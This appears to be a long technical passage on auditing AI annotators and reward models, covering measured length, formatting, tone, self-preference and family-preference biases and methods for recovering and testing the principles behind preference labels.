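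Even so, the correction makes a large difference. When Reber and colleagues compared the average scores of unedited long and short responses, several reward models seemed to have a strong length bias. With double rewriting, the estimates shrank so much that the researchers attribute most of the apparent bias to the uncorrected measurement. One reward model whose developers had tried to remove its length bias had improved less than the simple averages suggested.

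Better editing instructions also help. The padding prompt in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) requires sentences that are "relevant to the topic but semantically redundant" and forbids new information. Other studies have people check the edits. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 250 padded answers and 250 answers with altered sentiment against the originals to see whether the edits had damaged quality. Each pair received three ratings.

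An auditor can combine these checks by rating both versions on every listed trait, not just the edited one. If the "longer" versions also score higher on detail or formality, the pairs need another round of editing. Formatting can be isolated more cleanly because software can strip headings, bold text and list markers without changing the words.

### How large the biases are in recent models

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses two kinds of edits to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In 50 pairs, one version adds elaboration but no new facts. In another 25, one version is a thorough answer and the other is the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that values only content should have no preference in the first set and should prefer the full answer in the second. Another 50 pairs test for formatting bias by presenting the same content in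 Markdown and in plain prose, with each pair shown in both orders.

The padding and Markdown scores in the table are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the padded or Markdown version, minus the share in which it preferred the other version. A score of zero means no overall preference.

| Judge | Padding | Chose the complete answer | Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
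| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |

All five judges recognised complete answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama also favoured padded ones. Soumik reads Claude's score as a preference for concise answers. With 50 pairs and no ties, however, a score must reach about 0.28 in either direction to rule out chance, so Claude may have no preference.

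The judge's prompt also affects length bias. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores, with the order swapped, GPT-4o's padding score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. A prompt that improves an annotator in other respects can apparently make it favor longer responses.

Four of the five judges prefer Markdown much more strongly than the two people who rated 30 of the same pairs. The two people, one of them Soumik, chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. This is a small check, and the two people agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, which suggests that people have no firm preference between the versions.

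These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so an auditor can use the figures to decide what to test in a newer annotator, but not to estimate the results.

Reward models have changed more visibly. The benchmark RM-Bench has a Hard setting in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models score near chance (50%) in this setting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores of 42.1% and 49.3% for two of the four reward models from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Skywork's newer V2 model based on Llama 3.1 8B reaches 86.5%, or 93.5% when trained on the full set of 40 million pairs. The smallest V2 model scores only 54.8%.

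Some newer reward models are biased against long answers rather than towards them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models, including three from the V2 series, school mathematics questions with three answers each: a correct one of about 171 words, a padded correct one of about 477, and an incorrect one of about 184. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. An older model did better when the correct answer was padded, but several newer ones did worse, sometimes preferring the short incorrect answer to the long correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove the preference for length created the opposite bias.

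They also tested tone by adding only "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer. When the correct answer began with this phrase, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without the phrase to the same answer with it. The second result is more worrying, because a developer would want to reward admitting doubt about a wrong answer.

### When a preference for length or structure is legitimate

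People made nearly the same choices as the AI annotators, so the 89.5% skew toward structure is less extreme than it looks by itself. If the aim is to train a model whose answers people like, those labels are suitable.

The right amount of structure also depends on the request. In Soumik's pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown for mathematics and factual questions but showed no preference in creative writing. Some of this may be good judgement, because headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow. An average over all topics would hide the difference, so edited pairs, like extracted principles, need separate results for each type of request.

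Whether a preference for length is a bias also depends on the developer's instructions. The annotator for LLM-jp-4, gpt-oss-120b, works from a rubric that rewards depth, and deeper answers are usually longer. It is following its instructions if it prefers a longer version for the added substance, but not if it prefers a version that repeats itself.

However, the human majority is not always the right standard. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people picked the sycophantic version about half the time, and a developer may want an annotator that picks it less often. The mathematics test of Fein and colleagues relies less on taste, because padding should not make a wrong answer beat a right one, even for people who like long answers. Such tests only work for questions with a known answer, so on open-ended requests the auditor still needs people to judge whether the edit improved the response.

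### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

Edited pairs test a bias that someone has already thought of. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. It starts with a library of seven known biases and a set of pairs in which one response is known to be worse. It then repeats the following steps up to four times.

1. A second model, called the teacher, rewrites each worse response to appeal to a bias drawn at random from the library.
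2. The judge under test compares the pairs and explains its choices. The method keeps the pairs it gets wrong.
3. The judge explains its mistaken reasoning further, which tends to expose more of what it was responding to.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest, and merges similar ones.
5. The teacher applies each new candidate to every worse response in a separate test set, JudgeBench, whose 620 pairs have objectively correct answers. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate joins the library.

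Step 5 edits pairs of responses and compares the judge's choices with the correct answer instead of human opinion. It tests whether a feature can make the judge choose a wrong answer, which is more serious than favoring one of two equally good answers.

With Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, the search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. On average, the biases raised error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had fewer biases. The biases included a "novelty bias" towards unusual information and an "exact match bias" towards answers that repeat the wording of a source.

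The counts overstate how many separate biases there are. The 14 found in Qwen3-8B include both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", along with similar-sounding elaboration, explanation and information biases. The test in step 5 is also lenient, because any rise in the error rate counts as a pass. "Moral licensing" passed by raising Qwen3-8B's error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. In later rounds, the model's error rate on the unedited pairs was also 37.1%. The elaboration bias is much more convincing, because it raised the error rate to 46.8%.

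Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations for the results. One was that the rewriting had accidentally corrected some wrong answers. They used another model to compare the answers and found that the two responses in a pair agreed in 8.5% of cases after rewriting, up from 6.6% before, too small a change to explain most of the errors.

The other possible explanation was length, since the rewritten responses were longer. On RewardBench, the rewriting raised a Llama model's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the rewritten responses back to their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. For a Mistral model, the three figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. The researchers conclude that length is not the main cause because some of the increase remains, but only 3.0 of the 21.5 points remain for Llama and 1.4 of 20.0 for Mistral. Cutting a response can also remove the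 biased material or leave the response visibly unfinished, so the check doesn't show how much of the increase was due to length. Rewriting the responses to a fixed length from the start would be a better test.

Some of the biases carry over to stronger judges. The researchers edited the worse responses in JudgeBench to show ten biases first found in the smallest model, then kept the pairs that Qwen3-32B misjudged in both orders. After people removed faulty pairs, 1,178 remained, with the worse responses only 8.4% longer than before. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on the original JudgeBench to 74.7% on these pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 23.4% to 47.5%. Because the researchers selected pairs that one model had already misjudged, these rates show that the models share the weaknesses but don't measure how often the weaknesses affect ordinary labels.

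An auditor can use the same loop on an annotator's own pairs if some of those pairs have known answers, then test the surviving biases on fresh pairs with a proper significance threshold. A shorter list is also easier to check by hand. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a later search that generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores and filters them with counterfactual edits. From 50 pairs scored by a Mistral-based reward model, the search found six candidate biases, few enough for people to judge edited pairs for each.

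## Measuring self-preference separately from quality

Self-preference is an annotator's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. An auditor can test for length bias by padding a response, but self-preference needs a different test because an auditor can't edit a response so that only its author changes. In Yagubyan's study, for example, GPT-4o-mini mostly picked its own responses, but this may have been because it favoured its own writing or because its answers were better.

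### Why the raw rate misleads

Suppose an annotator picks its own response in 70 of 100 pairs. If a trusted reference picks the annotator's response in 62 of the same 100 pairs, only the 8-point difference might reflect bias. Without the reference, we couldn't tell a fair annotator that writes good responses from a biased one that writes mediocre responses.

The 8 points are also a net figure. The annotator might pick its own response in 58 of the 62 pairs it deserved to win and in 12 of the 38 it deserved to lose. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the gap into these two kinds of error:

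$$\text{gap}=\underbrace{(1-a)\,u}_{\text{unearned credit}}-\underbrace{a\,(1-r)}_{\text{missed merit}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of pairs in which the annotator's own response is better, $r$ is the share of those pairs in which the annotator picks it, and $u$ is the share of the remaining pairs in which the annotator picks it. In the example, the unearned credit is 12 points and the missed merit is 4.

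Random errors can create a gap between how often an annotator picks its own responses and how often they are better, even without self-preference. Suppose an annotator's responses are better in 30% of pairs, and it misjudges 20% of pairs regardless of which model wrote which response. It will pick its own response 38% of the time (0.8 × 30% plus 0.2 × 70%), which is 8 points too often. If its responses were better in 70% of pairs, the same error rate would give 62%, which is 8 points too few. Random errors therefore make weak models seem to favour their own responses and strong models seem to do the opposite.

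### Where the reference comes from

Human labels are the most direct reference for quality. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared the verdicts of eight models with human votes from Chatbot Arena, on pairs that included the judging model's own response. GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs in which they preferred its response, but on only 42.5% of those in which they preferred the other response. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models.

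In the published counts, people preferred GPT-4's response in 87.6% of the 2,238 pairs and GPT-4 preferred it in 89.9%, a gap of only 2.3 points.

The two results differ so much because the first measure gives equal total weight to the 278 pairs that GPT-4 lost and the 1,960 that it won, and human mistakes would be concentrated in the lost pairs. Suppose GPT-4's response was really better in 95% of pairs and people picked the wrong response 8% of the time. People would then prefer the other response in 12.2% of pairs, close to the actual 12.4%, and would be wrong in 62% of those pairs. A judge that never made a mistake would score about 0.62 on this measure, higher than GPT-4's 0.520, so GPT-4's score is compatible with no self-preference. Collecting several votes per pair would reduce the problem.

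Tasks with checkable answers avoid human error in judging quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and coding tasks. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

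When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. Qwen2.5-72B's answer was correct in 96.6% of the mathematics pairs where it picked its own. Judges that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three tasks. But when Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it picked its own 86% of the time, and stronger models tended to do this more than weaker ones. There are few such cases, because a strong model rarely fails where another succeeds, and they come from the problems it finds hardest. The method also can't cover requests for advice or stories, which have no answer key.

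For open-ended requests, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses other models as the reference. Its DBG score is the win rate that a judge gives its own responses minus the win rate that the same responses get from a majority vote of three "gold" judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. This correction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own responses a 52.3% win rate against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was higher than the 50.0% that Llama gave them but lower than the gold judges' 54.5%. Comparing only Qwen's and Llama's judgments would suggest mild self-preference by Qwen, but its DBG score is negative.

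Gold judges can serve as a measure of quality only if their biases cancel out. If all three favor the formatting that the tested model uses, the score will not reflect that model's bias. On 100 questions, the gold judges agreed with people on 74% of pairs, although the overall win rates were only three points apart. The score is also subject to sampling error. With the study's 500 questions per dataset and a judge that disagrees with the reference on a quarter of them, the margin of error is about 4.4 points. The 2.1% score for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is well within that margin.

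Another approach tests only pairs of roughly equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score responses from 20 models, and kept pairs whose scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Three experts who grouped 1,000 of the responses by quality agreed with 79.8% of the resulting classifications. The researchers then counted how often each model picked its own response in both presentation orders, and subtracted a baseline rate measured on pairs written by other models.

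LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own response in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own responses, nine disfavoured them, and three showed little preference either way.

Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove a judge's general taste in style, though they intend it to. Their definition counts every pair of other models' responses in both directions, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style the judge prefers. If LongCat prefers a style that its own responses happen to have, that preference will count as self-preference. To separate style preference from self-preference, an auditor would have to give the same pairs to other judges.

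### Recognition and familiarity

Annotators usually aren't told who wrote the responses, so a real self-preference needs some other cause, possibly that the model recognises its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own news summaries with summaries by people and by each other. GPT-4 correctly identified which summary it had written 73.5% of the time.

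The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own summaries. Both became more than 90% accurate, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with recognition. The link also appeared in individual pairs. For GPT-3.5 on one dataset, the rank correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 before training to 0.74 after.

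This is suggestive, but a third factor could drive both recognition and preference. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and these models fell on the same line. They accept that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. Their experiment also had no human ratings of which summaries were better. The models' choices were unstable too, since swapping the order of the summaries reversed 25% of GPT-4's choices, 58% of GPT-3.5's and 89% of Llama 2's.

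Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the text. A model's own outputs tend to have low perplexity for it. Of six open models, five tended to choose the response with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity difference, four of the six judged their own responses much like anyone else's.

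That pattern is expected if familiarity matters rather than authorship. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the highest self-preference score. Another model, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured low-perplexity text more than people did but underrated its own responses, which the familiarity explanation doesn't predict.

Both explanations imply that self-preference should fall when a model's style is removed. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' responses in the same style. Their DBG score for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. Style therefore seems to matter, but this result can't show whether the judge recognised its own style or found it familiar without recognising it.

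### Errors on hard questions

The third explanation is that judges make more mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves. A judge that got a problem wrong may not be able to tell which of two answers is right, and will often guess its own. Roytburg and colleagues separate such guesses from self-preference by changing the author. They take cases in which a judge's response lost to an opponent's, according to an answer key or gold judges. They replace the judge's response with one from a different model that also lost to that opponent on the same question. If the judge picks the substitute as often as it picked its own response, its errors don't depend on authorship.

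The control changes which models appear biased. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes comparing their own responses to AlpacaEval questions with those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The middle column shows the average probability the judge gave to its own response when that response was the worse one. The last column shows how much this exceeds the probability it gave to substitutes.

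| Judge size (parameters) | Probability for own worse response | Excess over substitutes (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | +3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 |

Chen, Wang and colleagues had concluded from the same comparison that larger models have less self-preference, because the DBG score was 41.7% for the smallest Qwen model and 2.1% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The substitutes show that the smallest model chose almost at random, whoever wrote the responses. The 32-billion-parameter model seldom picked its own worse response, but difficulty explains less than half of the probability it gave to those responses.

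Part of that excess could still reflect quality. A substitute only has to lose to the same opponent, so a large judge's losing response may be better than the smaller models' losing responses that replace it. This matters less on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where an answer is either right or wrong. There the excess also rose with size, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter one. Roytburg and colleagues also tried limiting substitutes to those with the same wrong answer, or to models of similar ability, and got consistent but noisier results.

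They attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty. That figure is an average of percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the judge picked its own worse responses less often than it picked the substitutes. In the average, these cases cancel some of the self-preference found elsewhere. In 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task in the main results, the judge still favoured its own responses by a statistically significant amount. The excess in those 28 averaged about 10 points, a quarter of the uncorrected rate, and reached 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU.

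The largest negative results come from news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less than the substitutes. GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, so they may have been better than its own summaries even though they lost.

The self-preference that remains after separating out quality therefore depends on both the model and the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on revising text to meet checkable instructions and found weak or no self-preference. Reasoning doesn't reliably remove this remaining self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, but the results were mixed when Roytburg and colleagues repeated this with substitutes. For Qwen2.5-14B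 on mathematics problems, the excess was −2.8 points without reasoning and +18.4 with it.

### What happens when the judge sees an author label

An annotator may also learn who wrote a response, or think it has. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested the effect of this on ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove differences in writing style, they had each model choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 instead of writing text. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria.

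Without author labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also liked its selections. The researchers then adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how generously each judge scored, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. After this, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. A simple classifier could name the model behind a selection half the time, against 10% by chance, so each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet they gained no advantage on average. Individual judges still differed, and the task didn't test what happens when judges can recognise prose.

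The researchers then described each selection to the judge as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

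A second experiment used research proposals that another model had rewritten to reduce differences in style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A label can thus change which qualities a judge attributes to a response as well as the overall score.

Most preference pipelines don't include an author label, so this effect shouldn't appear in their data by default. It could still arise if the prompt names a model, or if a response mentions the company that made the model that wrote it. Earlier evidence suggests that false labels can outweigh any ability a model has to recognize its own text. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the source labels on one of their two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summaries labeled as their own.

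### Family preference

When a developer uses a large model to label a smaller sibling's responses, neither model judges its own outputs, but the two may still share training data and style. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues measured family preference in this setting in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). Judges from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared responses from all four families to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own outputs. Every judge labelled every pair in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. If a judge's verdict reversed when the order changed, each side received half a win.

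The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. This repeats the mistake of using the raw rate, because a strong family deserves more support from every judge. The better comparison keeps the responses fixed and changes the judge. Let $b_f$ be the general strength of family $f$'s responses, and $\gamma_{ff}$ the extra support they get from their own family's judge. With four families, the two measures are

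$$\text{across families}=\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f+\gamma_{ff}),\qquad \text{across judges}=\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

Only the second does not depend on $b_f$. In the table below, support is the average share of a win that a judge gives a family. The third column follows from the second because each judge's support for the four families must sum to 2.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Same judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for this family | Difference across families | Difference across judges |
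| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

Compared across judges, Qwen's and Yi's judges favor their own family's responses equally, by 7.6 points. The first measure makes Qwen's judge look strongly biased and Yi's look fair because Qwen wrote the strongest responses and Yi the weakest.

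The average lift was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. It remained after statistical controls for length, general quality and similarity of style. On 248 items that two human annotators labeled the same way, adding their label to the regression barely changed the family effect (0.370 before, 0.382 after). The lift may be an underestimate, because 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the order changed, and reversed pairs add nothing to it.

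Familiarity seems to explain much of the effect. Judges assigned about twice the per-token probability to responses from their own family as to responses from other families. Adding this probability to the regression cut the family effect by 61%, though a significant effect remained. Awuni and colleagues don't interpret the 61% as the share of the effect that familiarity causes, since a response can be both easier to predict and better. All four families are several generations old, so the size of the effect may differ for newer annotators.

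### Auditing an annotator whose family wrote some of the responses

Developers can reduce self-preference by reserving one model family for judging, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends, although overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias. An auditor of an existing dataset has to measure self-preference instead.

1. **Identify the authors.** The auditor records which model wrote each response and groups the models by family. The test uses pairs with exactly one response from the annotator's family. If the dataset doesn't record authors, the auditor can't separate family preference from a preference for certain styles.

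2. **Look for author labels.** The auditor searches the annotation prompt and the responses for names of models and developers. Pairs with such names need a separate analysis, preferably with a second round of labels after the auditor has removed the names.

3. **Collect reference labels on the same pairs.** Several annotators from unrelated families should label each pair in both orders, alongside the audited annotator. For a subset, the auditor also needs several human votes per pair or, where possible, a check of the correct answer. If the human votes and the unrelated annotators give the family's responses different win rates, the unrelated annotators are a poor stand-in for quality.

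4. **Compare annotators on the same responses.** The first estimate of family preference is the audited annotator's win rate for its family's responses minus the reference win rate for those responses. The annotator's win rate for other families is not a substitute for the reference.

5. **Control for difficulty.** For each pair that the family's response should have lost, the auditor replaces that response with one from an unrelated model that also lost to the same opponent. The substitute should be about as good, or as wrong in the same way. The auditor then repeats the comparison for pairs that the family's response should have won.

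6. **Test whether style explains the rest.** The auditor adds length, formatting and the other measured traits to a regression on the labels, together with a term for the annotator's own family. If the family term disappears, the annotator probably likes a style that its family uses. That preference still affects the labels, but it would also benefit unrelated models that write the same way. With an open-weight annotator, the auditor can add the probability of each response as a measure of familiarity.

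The number of pairs needed depends on how often the annotator and the reference disagree. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, about 370 pairs are enough to detect an 8-point gap with 80% power at the 5% level, while a 3-point gap takes about 2,600. As before, the auditor should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole prompts.

The opening example, scaled up to 2,000 pairs, shows how much the fifth step can change the result. The annotator picks its own family's response in 1,400 pairs and the reference does so in 1,240, a gap of 160. In the 760 pairs where the reference picks the other response, the annotator still picks its family's 240 times, or 31.6%. Suppose the annotator picks losing substitutes from unrelated models 25% of the time. Ordinary error then accounts for 190 of the 240. If the annotator recognises winning responses equally well whoever wrote them, family preference changed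 about 50 labels, or 2.5% of the total.

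## Checking whether the recovered principles were the ones applied

Two lists of principles can reconstruct the same labels equally well and have almost nothing in common. Clifford and colleagues ran the original ICAI algorithm on PRISM with DeepSeek v3.1 and again with GPT-4o-mini, and the resulting constitutions matched 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out labels. DeepSeek's list favours responses that show understanding of the user's concern, focus on relationships or stay in character. GPT-4o-mini's list favours responses that invite the user to elaborate, avoid mentioning failed recipes or give advice on cash flow. Clifford and colleagues picked these two runs because their scores were so close, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

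The way an auditor selects principles can have a similar effect. Clifford and colleagues chose 30 principles by net gain, and chose 30 from the same candidates by repeatedly adding whichever principle most improved a majority vote. The net-gain lists contained more near-duplicates, but a language model matched 64.1% of held-out labels with them and 64.5% with the other lists.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* warns that its principles correlate with the labels, but that this does not prove the annotators used them. It refers to the Rashomon effect, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

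More labels of the same kind won't settle the matter. For any two constitutions,

$$\text{accuracy}_1-\text{accuracy}_2=\Pr(\text{only 1 correct})-\Pr(\text{only 2 correct})$$

If the accuracies are equal, each constitution is right on half of the pairs where the two disagree. A larger sample from the same dataset will narrow the margin of error without showing that either one is more accurate.

Accuracy of around 65% is also easy to reach. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that rules ignoring the quality being judged still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

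### Turning principles into decisions

Even a correct list of principles doesn't determine every label unless it specifies how to resolve conflicts between them. Clifford and colleagues divide reconstruction into three roles. A discoverer model reads labelled pairs and proposes principles. A second model votes on each pair under each principle. (They call it the annotator, but "voting model" avoids confusion with the AI annotator under audit.) An executor then turns the principles into one label per pair. In ICAI, the executor is a language model with the constitution in its prompt. It can weigh the principles in any way, and its own preferences can determine the label where the principles are vague.

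They compared this executor with more transparent ones on 18 combinations of dataset and model. A majority vote counts how many principles favour each response. A priority vote follows whichever applicable principle was most accurate in training. A decision tree and LightGBM, which combines many trees, learn a rule from the votes and the labels. The table gives average results on held-out pairs for principles from the original algorithm and from ICAI+, the refined version.

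| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with LLM, original | Agreement with LLM, ICAI+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

Given the same original principles, the LLM and the majority vote choose the same response on 73.4% of pairs. Combined with their accuracies, this means that only the LLM is right on 15.2% of pairs and only the majority vote on 11.4%. The two methods therefore differ in more than accuracy. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since an LLM doesn't always repeat its answers. Still, an auditor who reports only the constitution leaves out how it was applied, and that choice affects about a quarter of the labels.

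For example, suppose response A is more formal and includes an example, while response B answers the question more directly. On past labels, the formality principle was right 58% of the time, the example principle 60% and the directness principle 75%. A majority vote picks A by two to one, but a priority vote picks B because the directness principle was right most often.

Another option is to weight each vote by the log-odds of its accuracy, which is correct if the principles make independent errors. The two votes for A then get weights of 0.32 and 0.41, and the vote for B gets 1.10, so B wins with a probability of 59%. If directness had been right only 65% of the time, its vote would get 0.62, and A would win with a probability of 53%. But if formal responses nearly always include examples, the two votes for A should count for little more than one, and B would win even with directness at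 65%. All of these are reasonable ways to apply the same three written principles.

An auditor can check the labels on pairs where several weak principles oppose a strong one. If the annotator usually sided with the strong one, a majority vote is the wrong description of its rule.

A fitted decision tree is poor evidence of whether the annotator applied the recovered principles. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ leaves to reproduce a majority vote over $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd. For 29 principles that is 16,384 leaves, far more than the 800 training pairs in their largest datasets. A fixed order of priority needs only 59 leaves. A small tree will therefore look like a list of priorities even if the annotator weighs every principle equally. With ICAI+ principles, their trees agreed with the priority vote on 95.5% of pairs and with the majority vote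 on 83.7%.

### What ICAI+ improves

ICAI+ changes how the discoverer produces principles. The voting model tests each candidate principle on up to 100 labelled pairs. The algorithm drops candidates that rarely apply or, in most runs, are less than 55% accurate. The discoverer rewrites candidates that are between 55% and 65% accurate after it is shown examples where they succeeded and failed. This continues until 50 principles remain.

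The refined principles read more like rules than the original ones do. For example, one original principle favours the response with "more specific hashtags", while a refined one favours "concrete feature specifics, except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

Refinement raised the LLM's accuracy by only one point but the majority vote's by 3.9. The second gain is more informative because a majority vote can't add its own preferences when deciding between principles. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the LLM had been making up for weak principles, which is consistent with these gains. They also found that ten-principle majority votes did significantly better with rewritten principles than with principles that had only passed the filter.

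The exceptions also leave more to the voting model's judgment. Another refined principle requires correct and complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy", so the model has to decide how much detail is excessive. Different models should agree more about what the principles mean if refinement made them clearer, but their agreement hardly rose. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with the refined ones. Their agreement on whether a principle applied at all fell from 82.8% to 80.9%.

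### One principle, different readings

A single model repeats its own vote only 80.5% of the time, so about 20 points of the disagreement between models is inconsistency within each model. Switching models adds about eight more, partly because of GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six. On the original principles, combinations that include it average 66% agreement, compared with 75% for the rest.

"The annotator prefers the more professional response" has a definite meaning only once someone defines "professional". To explain the labels, the auditor needs the annotator's own reading of the word, and so should have the annotator vote on the principles alongside an outside model. If their votes differ a lot, readers can't yet tell from the wording what the annotator rewards. The auditor can then replace the wording with something more concrete, such as the number of technical terms.

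### When the auditor shares the bias

Agreement between the two models doesn't prove that the reading is correct either, because they may share a bias. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reports that AI ratings of verbosity correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

The study's design makes this gap less striking. Three AI judges rated 2,500 responses from 25 models on the statement "The AI provided more information than what was asked for", while people rated only 300 of those responses, 12 per model. The correlations are calculated from the 25 models' averages, and the human averages are noisy, with a reliability of 0.31. Even if people's impressions followed length perfectly, this noise would limit their correlation with length to about 0.56. Correcting for it raises the human figure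 from 0.44 to about 0.79, not far below the judges' 0.87. The ratings also measure how wordy a response seems, not whether it should win, so they aren't direct evidence of a preference for length.

Another result from the same study is more relevant to shared bias. The 25 models also answered questionnaires about their own behaviour, and their self-reported responsiveness to users correlated 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings of their responses, but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the link to the judges. The difference between the two correlations is barely significant (p = 0.04, without correction for multiple tests), so the evidence is tentative. If it holds up, language models share a standard for responsiveness that people don't, and adding more AI judges would make their agreement look stronger without bringing their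 ratings closer to people's.

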